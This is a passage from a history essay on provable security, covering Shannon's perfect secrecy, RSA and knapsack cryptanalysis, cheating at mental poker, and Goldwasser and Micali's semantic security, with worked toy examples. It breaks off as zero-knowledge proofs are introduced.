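# Provable Security and Differential Privacy: How Secrecy and Privacy Were Defined Against All Adversaries, and Whether AI Alignment Could Be

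## Secrecy from Shannon to public keys, 1949–1981

In provable security, cryptographers state exactly what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack, then prove that no attacker within those limits can succeed, usually by assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. Differential privacy takes a similar approach to statistics by setting a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Computer scientists worked out the main definitions between 1982 and 2006. Before that, designers typically tested a new scheme against known attacks and used it if it survived, but many of these schemes later broke.

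Why did the definitions last where the ad hoc schemes failed, and could anyone define the desired properties of AI systems in the same way? The hardest of these to define is alignment, which means that an AI system acts as its developers and users intend, even in cases that tests do not cover. Those untested cases are the difficult part, and cryptographers faced a similar problem long before anyone built AI systems, because a cipher that withstands every attack its designer has tried may still fail against the next one.

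### The parts of a security definition

In a simple example, a sender picks "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, encrypts the choice and transmits the result, the ciphertext, over a line that an eavesdropper has tapped. The eavesdropper is the *adversary*, which in cryptography means any algorithm, within stated limits on computing power and access, that tries to break a guarantee. The limit on computing power is usually that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key's length. Access covers whatever the adversary can see or use, which here is the ciphertext, plus the encryption key if the scheme makes it public.

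A *security game* is a precisely specified interaction with the adversary, with a rule for when the adversary wins. In the example, the adversary receives the ciphertext, answers "yes" or "no", and wins if the answer is correct. A coin toss would win half the time, so cryptographers measure the adversary's *advantage*, which is how much better it does than guessing. An adversary that wins 51 per cent of the time has an advantage of one percentage point. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, gave a version for cases where the two answers are not equally likely. If a property holds for a random message with probability p, where p is at least one half, anyone can be right with probability p by always answering "yes", so only success beyond p counts.

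An adversary can always guess a key by luck, so most definitions allow a *negligible* advantage. *Randomness and Secrecy* (Blömer, 2006) defines a function as negligible if, for every polynomial p, it drops below 1/p(n) once n, the security parameter (roughly, the key length), is large enough. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰ is not, although at n = 100 the latter is already one in 10²⁰. The definition excludes 1/n¹⁰ because an efficient adversary can try a polynomial number of times, and somewhat more than n¹⁰ tries turn a chance of 1/n¹⁰ into near certainty, while no polynomial number of tries does that for 2⁻ⁿ.

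To show that all efficient adversaries fail, including those nobody has thought of, cryptographers usually use a *reduction*, a proof that any successful attack on a scheme would solve a problem assumed to be hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. The proof uses the attack without examining how it works, so it covers future attacks as well as present ones. The guarantee holds only if the problem is in fact hard.

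The order of the words in a definition of security also matters. The definition must fix one scheme and require it to resist every adversary. Requiring only that every adversary be resisted by some scheme is nearly worthless, because that can be true even if every scheme can be broken by some adversary. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, recognized this early. A footnote in his *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) describes cipher design as a two-move game in which the designer chooses a system and the codebreaker, after learning which one it is, chooses a method of attack.

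### Perfect secrecy

Shannon's paper grew out of a classified report that History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* dates to September 1945. The paper contains the first full definition of the kind just described. His adversary has unlimited time and labour. It has the ciphertext and knows which system the sender used and how likely each message and key was beforehand, but not which key was chosen. Shannon defended the assumption that the adversary knows the system as pessimistic and therefore safe, since users must expect any system to be discovered in the long run.

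A system has *perfect secrecy* if intercepting the ciphertext changes none of the adversary's probabilities for the possible messages. Whatever the prior probabilities were, the probability of every message M given any ciphertext E must equal the probability of M before the interception. Shannon used Bayes' theorem to show that this is equivalent to a condition that is easier to check, which is that the probability of seeing E must be the same for every message M.

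The one-time pad, which Shannon called the Vernam system, meets the condition. The sender writes the message as a string of n bits, chooses an n-bit key uniformly at random, and combines the two bit by bit with exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 0 when two bits agree and 1 when they differ. The receiver applies the same key again to recover the message. For any message m and ciphertext c, exactly one key turns m into c, namely the XOR of m and c, and the sender picks that key with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Every ciphertext therefore has probability 2⁻ⁿ whatever the message, so the ciphertext carries no information about the message. In the yes-or-no game, one random key bit is enough to make the adversary's advantage exactly zero, without assuming that any problem is hard to solve.

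Perfect secrecy requires a long key, and Shannon proved that this is unavoidable. Suppose the adversary decrypts a ciphertext with every possible key, getting one message from each. If there are fewer keys than messages, at least one message never turns up. Its probability has dropped to zero, so the adversary has learned something from the ciphertext. Perfect secrecy therefore needs at least as many keys as messages, which for n-bit messages means a key of at least n bits. Senders cannot get around this by using a pad twice, because the XOR of two ciphertexts made with the same key cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages. Shannon thought such systems could be useful for correspondence at the highest levels of command, or where there are few possible messages. Everyone else would first have to exchange in secret as much key as they later wanted to send in messages.

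The last part of Shannon's paper considered codebreakers with finite time. The number of keys is a poor guide to how well a cipher resists them. Simple substitution, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another, has 26! keys, and Shannon estimated that a machine testing one key every microsecond would need trillions of years to run through them. People nevertheless solve such ciphers by hand, because they can test a guess about a single letter against letter frequencies without settling the rest of the key. Shannon wrote that checking the standard methods of attack was not enough: "we must be sure that no method whatever will break the system easily". He suggested building a cipher so that breaking it would require solving some problem already known to be laborious. This is the idea of a reduction, which cryptographers began to use routinely more than thirty years later. Shannon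 conceded that he could not define the ideas in this part of the paper precisely enough to prove theorems.

### What "secure" meant for the first public-key schemes

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed a way to avoid exchanging secret keys. In a public-key cryptosystem, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps another secret, without which nobody should be able to decrypt. Their paper, *New Directions in Cryptography*, offered techniques for building such a system but described the problem as still largely open. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon had a candidate, RSA, which first appeared publicly in *Scientific American* in August 1977, according to Boneh's *Twenty Years of Attacks on the RSA Cryptosystem* (1999).

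In RSA, the receiver multiplies two large primes p and q to get N, and publishes N with an exponent e that has no factor in common with (p−1)(q−1). To encrypt a number m, the sender computes the remainder of mᵉ on division by N. Anyone who knows p and q can compute a second exponent d that undoes the first. In a toy case with N = 33 (3 times 11) and e = 3, d is 7. The message 2 becomes 2³ = 8, and 8⁷ leaves remainder 2 on division by 33. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to factor their product.

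Public-key encryption cannot be perfectly secret. As Reyzin points out in *Encryption*, the public key and the ciphertext together determine the message, so an adversary with unlimited time could find it by searching. Security therefore has to come from limits on the adversary's computation. In these years, people took security to mean that an eavesdropper could not feasibly recover the message, which cryptographers later formalized as *one-way security*. The adversary gets the public key and the encryption of a message drawn uniformly at random, and wins by outputting the whole message. The scheme is one-way secure if every efficient adversary wins with only negligible probability. Blömer notes that nobody has proved that RSA meets even this definition. Its one-way security follows immediately from the widely believed assumption that inverting the RSA function on random inputs is hard.

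One-way security is a formal definition, with a game and a quantifier over adversaries, but it is far too weak. Blömer gives an example that needs no number theory. The scheme XORs each successive s-bit block of a long message with the same random s-bit key. Recovering an entire random message requires guessing the key, so an adversary succeeds with probability 2⁻ˢ and the scheme is one-way secure. But any eavesdropper can XOR two ciphertext blocks to cancel the key, and so can see which message blocks repeat.

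### Guesses, special messages and the leaked bit

The RSA of 1977 also has a weakness that is easy to exploit. Its encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same message under the same public key always gives the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper who suspects a particular message can encrypt it and compare. In the toy system, someone who intercepts 8 and knows that the message is either 2 or 5 can compute 2³ = 8 and 5³ = 125, which leaves remainder 26, and conclude that the message is 2. This adversary wins the yes-or-no game every time. Longer messages don't help if most of the text is predictable. Blömer imagines a company that sends its staff an encrypted note each morning consisting of a fixed sentence and a new password. If the password is four lower-case letters, at most 456,976 trial encryptions will find it. Goldwasser and Micali observed that every deterministic public-key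 scheme leaks something about the message, because "the encryption of this message is an even number" is itself a property of the message, and anyone holding the ciphertext can check it.

A reduction also did not help if it covered the wrong messages. Michael Rabin had proposed a variant of RSA with exponent 2, in which encrypting means squaring, and had proved that anyone who could decrypt just 1 per cent of ciphertexts could factor N. A square modulo N generally has four square roots. To factor N, one squares a random number i and gives the result to a box that decrypts 1 per cent of ciphertexts. When the box returns a root, half the time it is neither i nor −i, and then the greatest common divisor of N and the difference between the two roots is a factor of N. With N = 33 and i = 2, for example, the square is 4. The box might return 20, since 20² = 400 also leaves remainder 4, and the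 difference, 20 − 2 = 18, shares the factor 3 with 33. This method takes 200 tries on average.

Rabin's theorem does not guarantee the secrecy of real messages, although it looks like exactly what Shannon had wanted. The proof feeds the box squares of random numbers, whereas real messages are things like English sentences, which make up a vanishing share of the numbers below N. Goldwasser and Micali asked what happens if the box can decrypt every real message and nothing else. Given the square of a real message, the box returns that message, which the person trying to factor N already has. Given the square of a random number, it returns nothing, because almost certainly none of the four roots is a sentence. An adversary might therefore read all the mail and still be unable to factor N, without contradicting Rabin's theorem, which covers only messages chosen at random.

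RSA also reveals partial information, one bit about nearly every message. For an odd prime p and a number m that p does not divide, let the symbol (m/p) be +1 if m leaves the same remainder as some square on division by p, and −1 if it does not. For N = pq, the *Jacobi symbol* (m/N) is the product of (m/p) and (m/q), and it can be computed quickly without knowing p and q. The symbol of a product is the product of the symbols, so the symbol of mᵉ is (m/N)ᵉ. Since e shares no factor with the even number (p−1)(q−1), it is odd, and raising +1 or −1 to an odd power leaves it unchanged. The ciphertext therefore has the same Jacobi symbol as the message.

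| Message m | (m/3) | (m/11) | (m/33) | Ciphertext m³ mod 33 | Its symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 8 | +1 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 26 | −1 |

Half of the numbers that share no factor with N have symbol +1 and half have −1, so the eavesdropper can always rule out half of the possible messages. Whether leaking this one bit out of several hundred does harm depends on what the message means, and in a card game it did.

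### Cheating at mental poker

The computer scientist Robert Floyd had asked whether two people who do not trust each other could play a fair game of poker over the telephone. *Mental Poker* (Shamir, Rivest and Adleman, 1979) gave two answers, which together illustrate why limits on the adversary matter. The first was a proof that such a game is impossible. Suppose Alice and Bob are each dealt one card from a deck of three, and the messages they exchange leave some set of cards that Alice might hold. If the set contains only one card, Bob could in principle work out her card. If it contains all three, Bob cannot hold any card without risking that Alice has the same one. So the set must contain two cards, and by the same reasoning so must the set of cards that Bob might hold. But two pairs drawn from three cards must overlap, so sometimes both players will end up with the same card.

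They then gave a protocol that does it anyway. Bob encrypts the names of all 52 cards with his secret key, shuffles them and sends them to Alice. She picks five and returns them, and he decrypts these as his hand. She picks five more, adds a layer of encryption with her own secret key and sends them to Bob, who removes his layer and sends them back for her to decrypt. This works because encryption is again raising to a power, Mᴷ mod n, and the players can apply and remove their powers in any order. The contradiction disappears when the players have limited computing power, because either could find the other's cards only by an enormous computation.

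Shamir and colleagues concluded that "Alice has no way of knowing anything about Bob's hand", because only Bob knows his key. This does not follow. They required, among other properties, that nobody could feasibly derive the key or find two keys that make different cards look alike, but they required nothing about partial information. Encrypting a guess fails here, since the key is secret, but the argument from odd powers still applies. The key K is odd because it may not share a factor with the even number φ(n), the counterpart of (p−1)(q−1). A card whose number is a square modulo n therefore stays a square after encryption, and a non-square stays a non-square. Both players know the factors of n, so they can easily test whether a number is a square.

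For example, when n = 11, the squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, and a small deck might have two cards, numbered 2 and 3. Bob's possible keys, apart from the useless key 1, are 3, 7 and 9. They turn card 2 into 8, 7 or 6, none of which is a square, and card 3 into 5, 9 or 4, all of which are squares. Alice can therefore tell the cards apart without knowing the key. With a full deck, she can sort the 52 encrypted cards into two piles, work out from the public card names which pile has the higher proportion of aces, and deal herself a hand from it. The check at the end of the game, when both players reveal their keys, does not detect this.

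Richard Lipton used leaks of this sort to show how to cheat at the protocol. Repairs introduced new problems. Coppersmith's *Cheating at Mental Poker* described two further ways to cheat against a careless implementation. One works if the modulus is a prime p and p − 1 has a small prime divisor, and the other works if the cheater got to choose the random-looking bits used to extend the card names. Nobody in this exchange could say when the repairs would be finished, because there was no agreed definition of what the protocol had to hide. Goldwasser and Micali, who had set out to play poker safely, supplied such a definition for encryption. Their definition, semantic security, requires that the ciphertext be of no use for computing anything about the message.

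### The knapsack, proposed and broken

RSA leaked single bits, but a rival system was broken completely. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published it in 1978 and based it on the knapsack problem, where the task is to find which numbers in a given list of whole numbers add up to a given total. The general problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for a huge family of problems that have resisted decades of effort. Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* puts the basic scheme at more than 100 times the speed of RSA, for key sizes that people then thought comparable.

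Some knapsacks are easy to solve, and the scheme disguises one of these. In the list 2, 3, 7, 14, each number exceeds the sum of those before it, so anyone can find which numbers make up a total by working down from the largest. The receiver keeps this list secret, picks a modulus larger than its sum, say 31, and a multiplier, say 12, and publishes the remainders of 12 times each number: 24, 5, 22, 13. (The full scheme also shuffles them.) To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the sender adds the first, third and fourth published numbers and transmits 59. The receiver multiplies by 13, which undoes the 12 modulo 31, and gets 23. Then 14 fits, leaving 9; 7 fits, leaving 2; 3 does not fit; and 2 does, so the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1. An eavesdropper sees only 59 and the published list, which has no visible pattern.

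Odlyzko recounts several doubts that experts had early on. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so most instances of a problem could be easy even if some are hard. An attacker might also find a way to undo the disguise. Gilles Brassard had shown that if breaking a cryptosystem of this kind were as hard as the NP-complete problems, a conclusion would follow that complexity theorists would find very surprising, so the reduction everyone wanted probably did not exist. The total also leaked one bit of information about the message. In the example, 59 is odd, and the only odd public numbers are 5 and 13, so exactly one of those two is in the sum. Nobody ever found a way to exploit this bit, but specialists thought it a bad sign.

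Shamir and Zippel (1978), in *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme*, broke a simplified version of the scheme, reported that the full version seemed to resist their method, and suggested ways to strengthen it. Merkle and Hellman already had a stronger variant, which repeats the disguise several times with different moduli. Each such change answers the attacks known at the time. This is the reversed order of quantifiers: for each known attack there is a scheme that resists it, but no single scheme is shown to resist every attack.

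According to dhp (1982), in *Knapsack Code Broken*, a notice posted to the Usenet discussion network in May of that year, Shamir had been trying to break the code for years and found the way on 20 April. His attack goes for the disguise. Call the secret modulus M and the multiplier that undoes the disguise U. For each public number a there is a whole number k such that aU − kM equals the corresponding secret number b. Dividing by aM gives

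U/M − k/a = b/(aM).

In the recommended sizes, with n numbers in the list, a and M are around 2²ⁿ, but the smallest secret numbers are only around 2ⁿ. For those, the right-hand side is about 2⁻³ⁿ, so the fractions k/a are all extremely close to the unknown value U/M, and hence to each other. Five such fractions are generally enough to determine the k's, because numbers of that size very rarely give fractions so close together. Shamir noticed that he could find the k's in polynomial time with a recent theorem of Hendrik Lenstra on integer programming (solving inequalities in whole numbers). The attacker does not know which five public numbers to use, but there are only about n⁵ choices, so he can try them all. He then uses the k's to approximate U/M, and uses that approximation to find a pair of numbers that turns the public list into an easy knapsack. The pair does not have to be the receiver's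 own to decrypt messages.

*Scientific American* reported that Shamir had solved the knapsack problem. Lenstra, in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*, called the report inaccurate. The general problem was as hard as before, but the knapsack cryptosystem could be broken anyway because no one had proved that breaking it required solving the general problem. Lagarias proved that a version of the attack breaks a fraction of keys that approaches 1 as the list of numbers in the key gets longer.

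The Usenet notice had added that variations of the code still seemed to be secure. In 1983 Lagarias and Odlyzko published an attack that did not depend on a disguise and could solve many knapsacks directly if the public numbers were large enough. A year later Ernest Brickell broke the variation that applied the disguise repeatedly.

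## Semantic security, 1982–1984

In 1982 Goldwasser and Micali, then students at Berkeley, compared the public-key schemes of the day to a handkerchief over the face. Strangers will not recognize the wearer but a sister or close friend will, just as an adversary that cannot read random numbers might still read special messages, such as English sentences. Anyone can also see the wearer's height and hair colour, just as an adversary can learn partial information about a message, like the bit that RSA leaks. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984), the journal version of the work, aimed to rule out both weaknesses. Its requirement, called *semantic security*, is that whatever an efficient adversary can compute about a message from its ciphertext, it could also compute without the ciphertext.

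### Guessing with and without the ciphertext

The formal definition compares two games. In both, a sender draws a message m from a distribution that the adversary knows, and the adversary tries to guess f(m), where f is any function of the message. f(m) might be the whole message, its first letter, or whether it mentions a certain name.

In the game where the adversary sees nothing, its best strategy is to guess the most likely value of f, which has probability p. If a broker sends "buy" with probability 0.6, "sell" with 0.3 and "hold" with 0.1, then p is 0.6 for an adversary who wants the whole message and 0.9 for one who only wants to know whether the broker will trade.

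In the other game, the adversary sees the public encryption algorithm E, chooses f, and then receives a ciphertext c of the message. A scheme is semantically secure if, for every message distribution, every f and every efficient adversary A,

Pr[A(E, c) = f(m)] ≤ p + a negligible amount.

Under the definition, the broker's eavesdropper can still be right about trading 90 per cent of the time, as long as seeing the ciphertext doesn't improve on that rate. The 1984 wording also allows a negligible share of bad keys.

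The function f does not have to be easy to compute, or even computable. It could be whether the message, read as a computer program, would ever stop running, which no algorithm can decide in general. The 1982 version covered only yes-or-no properties that are easy to compute, and its main proof assumed that all messages were equally likely. The 1984 version allowed any distribution, so it avoided the limitation Goldwasser and Micali had criticized in Rabin's theorem, which covered only random messages. They described the result as Shannon's perfect secrecy for adversaries with limited computing power.

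Goldwasser and Micali also allowed for an eavesdropper who picks a codebreaking program after seeing the key. They modelled the adversary as a family of circuits, one for each key length, and required that the smallest successful circuit grow faster than any polynomial. A proof that every program fails once the key is long enough would not have protected users if "long enough" differed for each program, because a user has to pick a key length before the eavesdropper picks a program.

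### Why encryption needs coin tosses

The adversary may choose f after seeing E, so f(m) can be whether the encryption of m is even. A deterministic scheme's ciphertext always reveals this bit, so no such scheme can be semantically secure. The bit may interest no one, but excluding uninteresting bits from the definition would require specifying which bits those are, and in mental poker the bit that seemed harmless determined who got the aces.

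Encryption therefore has to be randomized, so that each message has a great many possible ciphertexts, all of which the receiver can decrypt. This also defeats trial encryption, because even a correct guess will almost certainly encrypt to a different ciphertext from the one that was sent.

Randomness alone is not enough, however, because a function can be hard to invert and still reveal a particular bit of its input. If Bob puts a secret bit at an agreed position in a long random number and encrypts the number with such a function, an eavesdropper may be able to recover the bit. For example, computing x from 2ˣ mod p is thought to be hard for suitable large primes p. Yet if the powers of 2 run through all the nonzero remainders, the last bit of x is easy to find, because x is even exactly when 2ˣ is a square modulo p. With p = 11, for instance, 2⁴ leaves remainder 5, which is a square, and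 2³ leaves 8, which is not.

Donald Johnson suggested hiding the position of the message bit too, by having the first 7 bits of a 100-bit number point to one of the other 93, which would carry the message. Goldwasser and Micali replied that a function might be hard to invert and still reveal those 7 bits and one of the other 93. An adversary would then guess the message bit correctly with probability 1/93 + ½ · 92/93, or about 50.5 per cent. Goldwasser and Micali needed a way to encrypt a single bit and a proof that no efficient adversary could do even that much better than chance.

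### Telling two messages apart

Their other definition, *polynomial security*, is easier to work with. It splits the adversary into a message-finder F and a line-tapper T. F sees the public encryption algorithm and outputs two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. T then receives an encryption of one of them and outputs 0 or 1. Let p₀ be the probability that T outputs 1 when the ciphertext encrypts m₀, and p₁ the probability when it encrypts m₁. The scheme is polynomially secure if no efficient F can find, with more than negligible probability, a pair of messages for which some efficient T makes |p₀ − p₁| more than negligible.

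Cryptographers now usually state this as a single game. The adversary picks m₀ and m₁, a coin toss decides which one to encrypt, and the adversary guesses which it was from the ciphertext. The guess is right with probability ½ + (p₁ − p₀)/2, and the scheme is secure if the amount above ½ is negligible for every efficient adversary. This property is called *indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack* because an adversary who holds the public key can encrypt any messages it chooses. The game doesn't refer to what the messages mean or how likely they are.

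### Turning one adversary into another

Goldwasser and Micali proved in 1984 that polynomial security implies semantic security. Sloan proved the converse in a 1986 master's thesis written under Micali, *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, which also covered a third definition by Andrew Yao. Each proof turns an adversary that breaks a cryptosystem under one definition into an adversary that breaks it under the other.

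Suppose, then, that A breaks semantic security, naming f(m) from the ciphertext with probability p + ε. Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, gave a short way of turning A into a T that tells two messages apart:

1. Draw m₀ and m₁ independently from the distribution on which A succeeds.
2. Take a ciphertext c of one of them, and run A on c to get an answer β.
3. If β equals f(m₀) but not f(m₁), output 0. If it equals f(m₁) but not f(m₀), output 1. Otherwise toss a coin.

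The conversion happens in step 2, where T uses A as a subroutine. Say c encrypts m₀. Then β equals f(m₀) with probability at least p + ε. It equals f(m₁) with probability at most p, because m₁ had no influence on c and no answer matches an independent message more often than that. T is right with probability

½ + ½ (Pr[β = f(m₀)] − Pr[β = f(m₁)]) ≥ ½ + ε/2.

If the broker's eavesdropper could name the message 70 per cent of the time instead of 60, T would be right at least 55 per cent of the time. This is an average over random pairs of messages, so T must be right at least that often for some particular pair.

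Step 3 works only if T can check whether β is the right value of f. Dodis and Ruhl limited the definition to functions that allow this, arguing that a guess is of little use to an adversary that cannot check it. The longer proof by Goldwasser and Micali needs no such limit, because their T never evaluates f. If A gave each answer about as often for one message as for any other, its answers would carry no information about m and it could not beat p. So for some messages, A must give some answer v noticeably more or less often than it does for a fixed reference message. Such a message and v can be found by sampling, and T then outputs 1 whenever A answers v.

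The converse has a much shorter proof. Suppose T can tell encryptions of m₀ from encryptions of m₁. Let the sender choose each message half the time, and let f(m) be 0 for m₀ and 1 for m₁. Without the ciphertext, nobody can guess f(m) correctly more than half the time. T can do so with the ciphertext, so it breaks semantic security.

This argument depends on being free to choose the distribution. Sloan noticed that it fails under the 1984 wording, which let the key-generation algorithm see a description of the message distribution first. He took a secure scheme and changed it so that, when the messages were uniformly random strings of n bits, it sent the string of all zeros and the string of all ones unencrypted. Anyone can tell those two ciphertexts apart, so the scheme is not polynomially secure. But each string turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average the flaw gives an adversary almost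 nothing, and the scheme still counts as semantically secure. A distribution containing only those two messages does not expose the flaw either, because the scheme generates sound keys for it. Sloan fixed the definition by requiring that keys be generated without knowledge of the distribution and be secure for every distribution. Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme already met this stricter requirement.

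### A scheme built on squares

To avoid the leak in RSA, Goldwasser and Micali encrypted each bit as a number with Jacobi symbol +1. Half the numbers with that symbol are squares modulo N, and nobody has published an efficient way to identify them without factoring N.

The receiver picks two large primes p and q and publishes N = pq, together with a number y that has symbol +1 but is not a square. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random x that shares no factor with N. For 0 the sender transmits x² mod N, which is a square, and for 1 the sender transmits yx² mod N, which is not. The receiver, who knows p, raises the ciphertext to the power (p − 1)/2 and takes the remainder on division by p. The result is 1 for a square and p − 1 for a non-square. (Both versions of the paper print the decoding rule with the two bits swapped.)

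With N = 77 (7 times 11) and y = 6, the exponent is 3:

| Bit | Random x | Ciphertext mod 77 | Remainder mod 7 | Cube mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 × 9 = 54 | 5 | 6 |

There are 15 possible ciphertexts for 0 and another 15 for 1. With a modulus N of practical size, there are about N/4 for each, far too many to list. The scheme is inefficient because it encrypts each bit of the message as a number as long as N. With a 2,048-bit modulus, a 1,000-bit message becomes a ciphertext of about two million bits.

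### From one bit to a whole message

The security proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether a number with Jacobi symbol +1 is a square modulo N. Gauss discussed this problem in 1801. Anyone who can factor N can solve it, but nobody knows whether solving it requires factoring. By 1984 Goldwasser, Micali and Po Tong had replaced the squares with a construction whose security did rest on the difficulty of factoring.

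Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 with 51 per cent accuracy. Encryptions of 0 are random squares and encryptions of 1 are random non-squares with symbol +1, so the adversary can tell squares from such non-squares with the same accuracy. But it might do well only on a few easy numbers and fail on the number z that the reduction needs to classify. The reduction therefore multiplies z by many random squares. The products are random squares if z is a square and random non-squares if it is not, so the adversary is tested on typical numbers instead of on z itself.

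The reduction then counts how often the adversary answers "square" on these products and on known squares, which anyone can make by squaring numbers, and compares the two counts. If the adversary is 51 per cent accurate, its rates of answering "square" for squares and for non-squares must differ by at least two percentage points. With a million questions for each count, the chance of misjudging a rate by more than half a point is at most 1 per cent, which is enough to classify z. An adversary that does slightly better than guessing on average can therefore be used to classify every number reliably.

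The public key also contains y, a known non-square, and Goldwasser and Micali showed that this does not help an adversary. Half of the numbers with symbol +1 are non-squares, so someone who lacks y can try random ones in its place until the adversary's answers separate known squares from other numbers.

All of this concerns one bit. To extend it to longer messages, Goldwasser and Micali used what cryptographers now call a *hybrid argument*. Suppose T can tell encryptions of 000 from encryptions of 111. One can get from one message to the other by changing a bit at a time, and measure how often T outputs 1 on encryptions of each string along the way:

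| String | 000 | 100 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time T outputs 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The total difference of 0.12 is spread over three steps, so at least one step accounts for 0.04 or more. The largest, 0.08, is between 100 and 110, which differ only in the middle bit. To test an unknown number z, the reduction builds a ciphertext from a fresh encryption of 1, then z, then a fresh encryption of 0. If z is a square, this encrypts 100, and if not, it encrypts 110. If the reduction guesses "non-square" when T outputs 1 and "square" otherwise, it is right 54 per cent of the time, and the counting method raises that to near certainty.

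For a message of ℓ bits, a difference of ε between the ends means a jump of at least ε/ℓ at some step. So if no efficient adversary can achieve a difference greater than 2⁻⁸⁰ on one bit, none can achieve more than about 2⁻⁷⁰ on a thousand bits. The argument works because the public key lets the reduction encrypt all the other bits itself. It also covers many messages under the same key, since a series of messages is a longer string of bits, whereas a one-time pad's key is safe to use only once.

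### A fair game of poker

Goldwasser and Micali then returned to mental poker with this scheme. In their version, Bob shuffles a deck and publishes it encrypted, with six bits and a separate modulus for each card. To draw a card, Alice has to learn the factors of one modulus without Bob learning which one.

For every modulus, the players run a coin-tossing protocol that gives Alice a random number x that Bob cannot see. She sends him x² and the Jacobi symbol of x, and he returns a square root of x² with that symbol. Bob has chosen his primes so that x and −x have the same symbol and the other two roots have the opposite one. For 51 of the moduli, Alice sends the correct symbol and gets back x or −x. For the card she wants, she sends the wrong symbol and gets back one of the other two roots, which together with x lets her factor the modulus, as in Rabin's proof. Bob cannot tell whether a symbol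 is correct because he does not know x.

Goldwasser and Micali proved that a player who could answer a yes-or-no question about a hidden card in the published deck with an advantage of one percentage point over guessing could also decide which numbers are squares. Lipton's trick of sorting the deck by a leaked bit relies on answering such a question. Goldwasser and Micali left the proof for combinations of cards, and for later stages of the game, to a final version of the paper.

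### What the definition leaves out

Semantic security does not hide the length of a message. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that all messages had the same length, and in the modern definition Reyzin gives, the adversary learns the length from the start. If a sender spells out "yes" or "no" at eight bits a letter and encrypts it with Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the ciphertext has 24 numbers for "yes" and 16 for "no", so an eavesdropper can tell them apart by counting. To prevent this, senders have to pad their messages to a common length.

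It also does not protect against tampering. An interceptor who multiplies a ciphertext by the public number y turns an encryption of 0 into an encryption of 1, or the reverse, without knowing which it was. In the toy system, 4 becomes 24, and 24 becomes 67, which is the square of 12. If the bit was the answer to a yes-or-no question, the receiver gets the wrong answer and cannot tell. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged in 1982 that their scheme did not withstand adversaries who altered messages or gained use of the decoding equipment.

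The definition also assumes that the secret key stays secret. Anyone who steals p and q can read every message, including old ones. Reyzin points out that popular operating systems offer no good way to keep a secret from unauthorized programs, and that computers often lack a good source of the random bits that encryption needs. An eavesdropper who can predict x can decrypt by checking whether the ciphertext is x² or yx². Senders must also be sure whose public key they are using, since an impostor who substitutes his own key can read whatever they encrypt with it.

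The guarantee does not cover every message. The proofs assume that adversaries and ordinary users pick messages without knowing the secret key. Sloan noted that the reduction to squares no longer works if the message is the decryption key itself, which designers of larger protocols sometimes want to send.

### Proving one definition and relying on the other

A direct proof of semantic security would have to cover every message distribution and every function, including functions that nobody can compute. Indistinguishability involves only two messages and a one-bit guess, and the reduction to squares could use that guess almost unchanged. One pair of messages, such as 2 and 5 in the toy RSA system, is also enough to show that a system lacks indistinguishability.

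But a user rarely cares whether an adversary can tell apart two messages of its own choosing. A company that encrypts a bid wants to know whether a rival could estimate the amount. Semantic security covers this, because the amount, its first digit and whether it exceeds a million are all functions of the message. The equivalence theorem lets a cryptographer prove indistinguishability, the simpler property, and promise the company semantic security. Semantic security is also sometimes more convenient in proofs. Reyzin says it can be much more powerful when encryption is part of a larger protocol, because it covers every function of the message at once.

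In Reyzin's version, for every efficient A that sees the ciphertext, there must be an efficient B that does not see it and computes f(m) nearly as well. B receives only the message's length and whatever side information A had. B can use A to do this. It generates its own pair of keys, encrypts a string of ones as long as the message, and runs A on the result. If A did noticeably better on the real ciphertext, one could use its success rate to distinguish an encryption of m from an encryption of ones, which indistinguishability forbids. Running an adversary on a substitute ciphertext made without the secret is an example of what cryptographers call simulation. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) identifies simulation as the technique behind semantic security, zero-knowledge proofs and protocols that let several parties compute on their joint secrets.

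## Zero-knowledge proofs are defined, 1985–1991

A proof normally convinces people by showing them why a claim is true, which also gives them the means to prove it to others. Someone who claims that N is the product of two primes can prove it by publishing the primes. Anyone can then check the claim by multiplying them, but can also decrypt every message encrypted under N. Goldwasser and Micali met this problem in mental poker. In *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, a talk on the history of the subject, Goldwasser recalled that their players ended a game by releasing the secret factors to show that they had followed the rules. She wanted to know whether a player could show this while keeping the factors secret.

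A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier of a claim and reveals nothing beyond the claim's truth. A written proof cannot do this for a claim the reader could not have checked alone. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) replaced the written proof with a conversation in which the verifier asks random questions, and used a simulator to define "reveals nothing" exactly.

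A shorter version of their paper appeared in 1985. According to Goldwasser, reviewers had rejected four versions since 1983, each under a different title, the first being "Proofs with untrusted oracles". She remembers the definitions improving with each submission. Rackoff joined for the fourth, and the reviewers accepted the fifth.

### A conversation about a square

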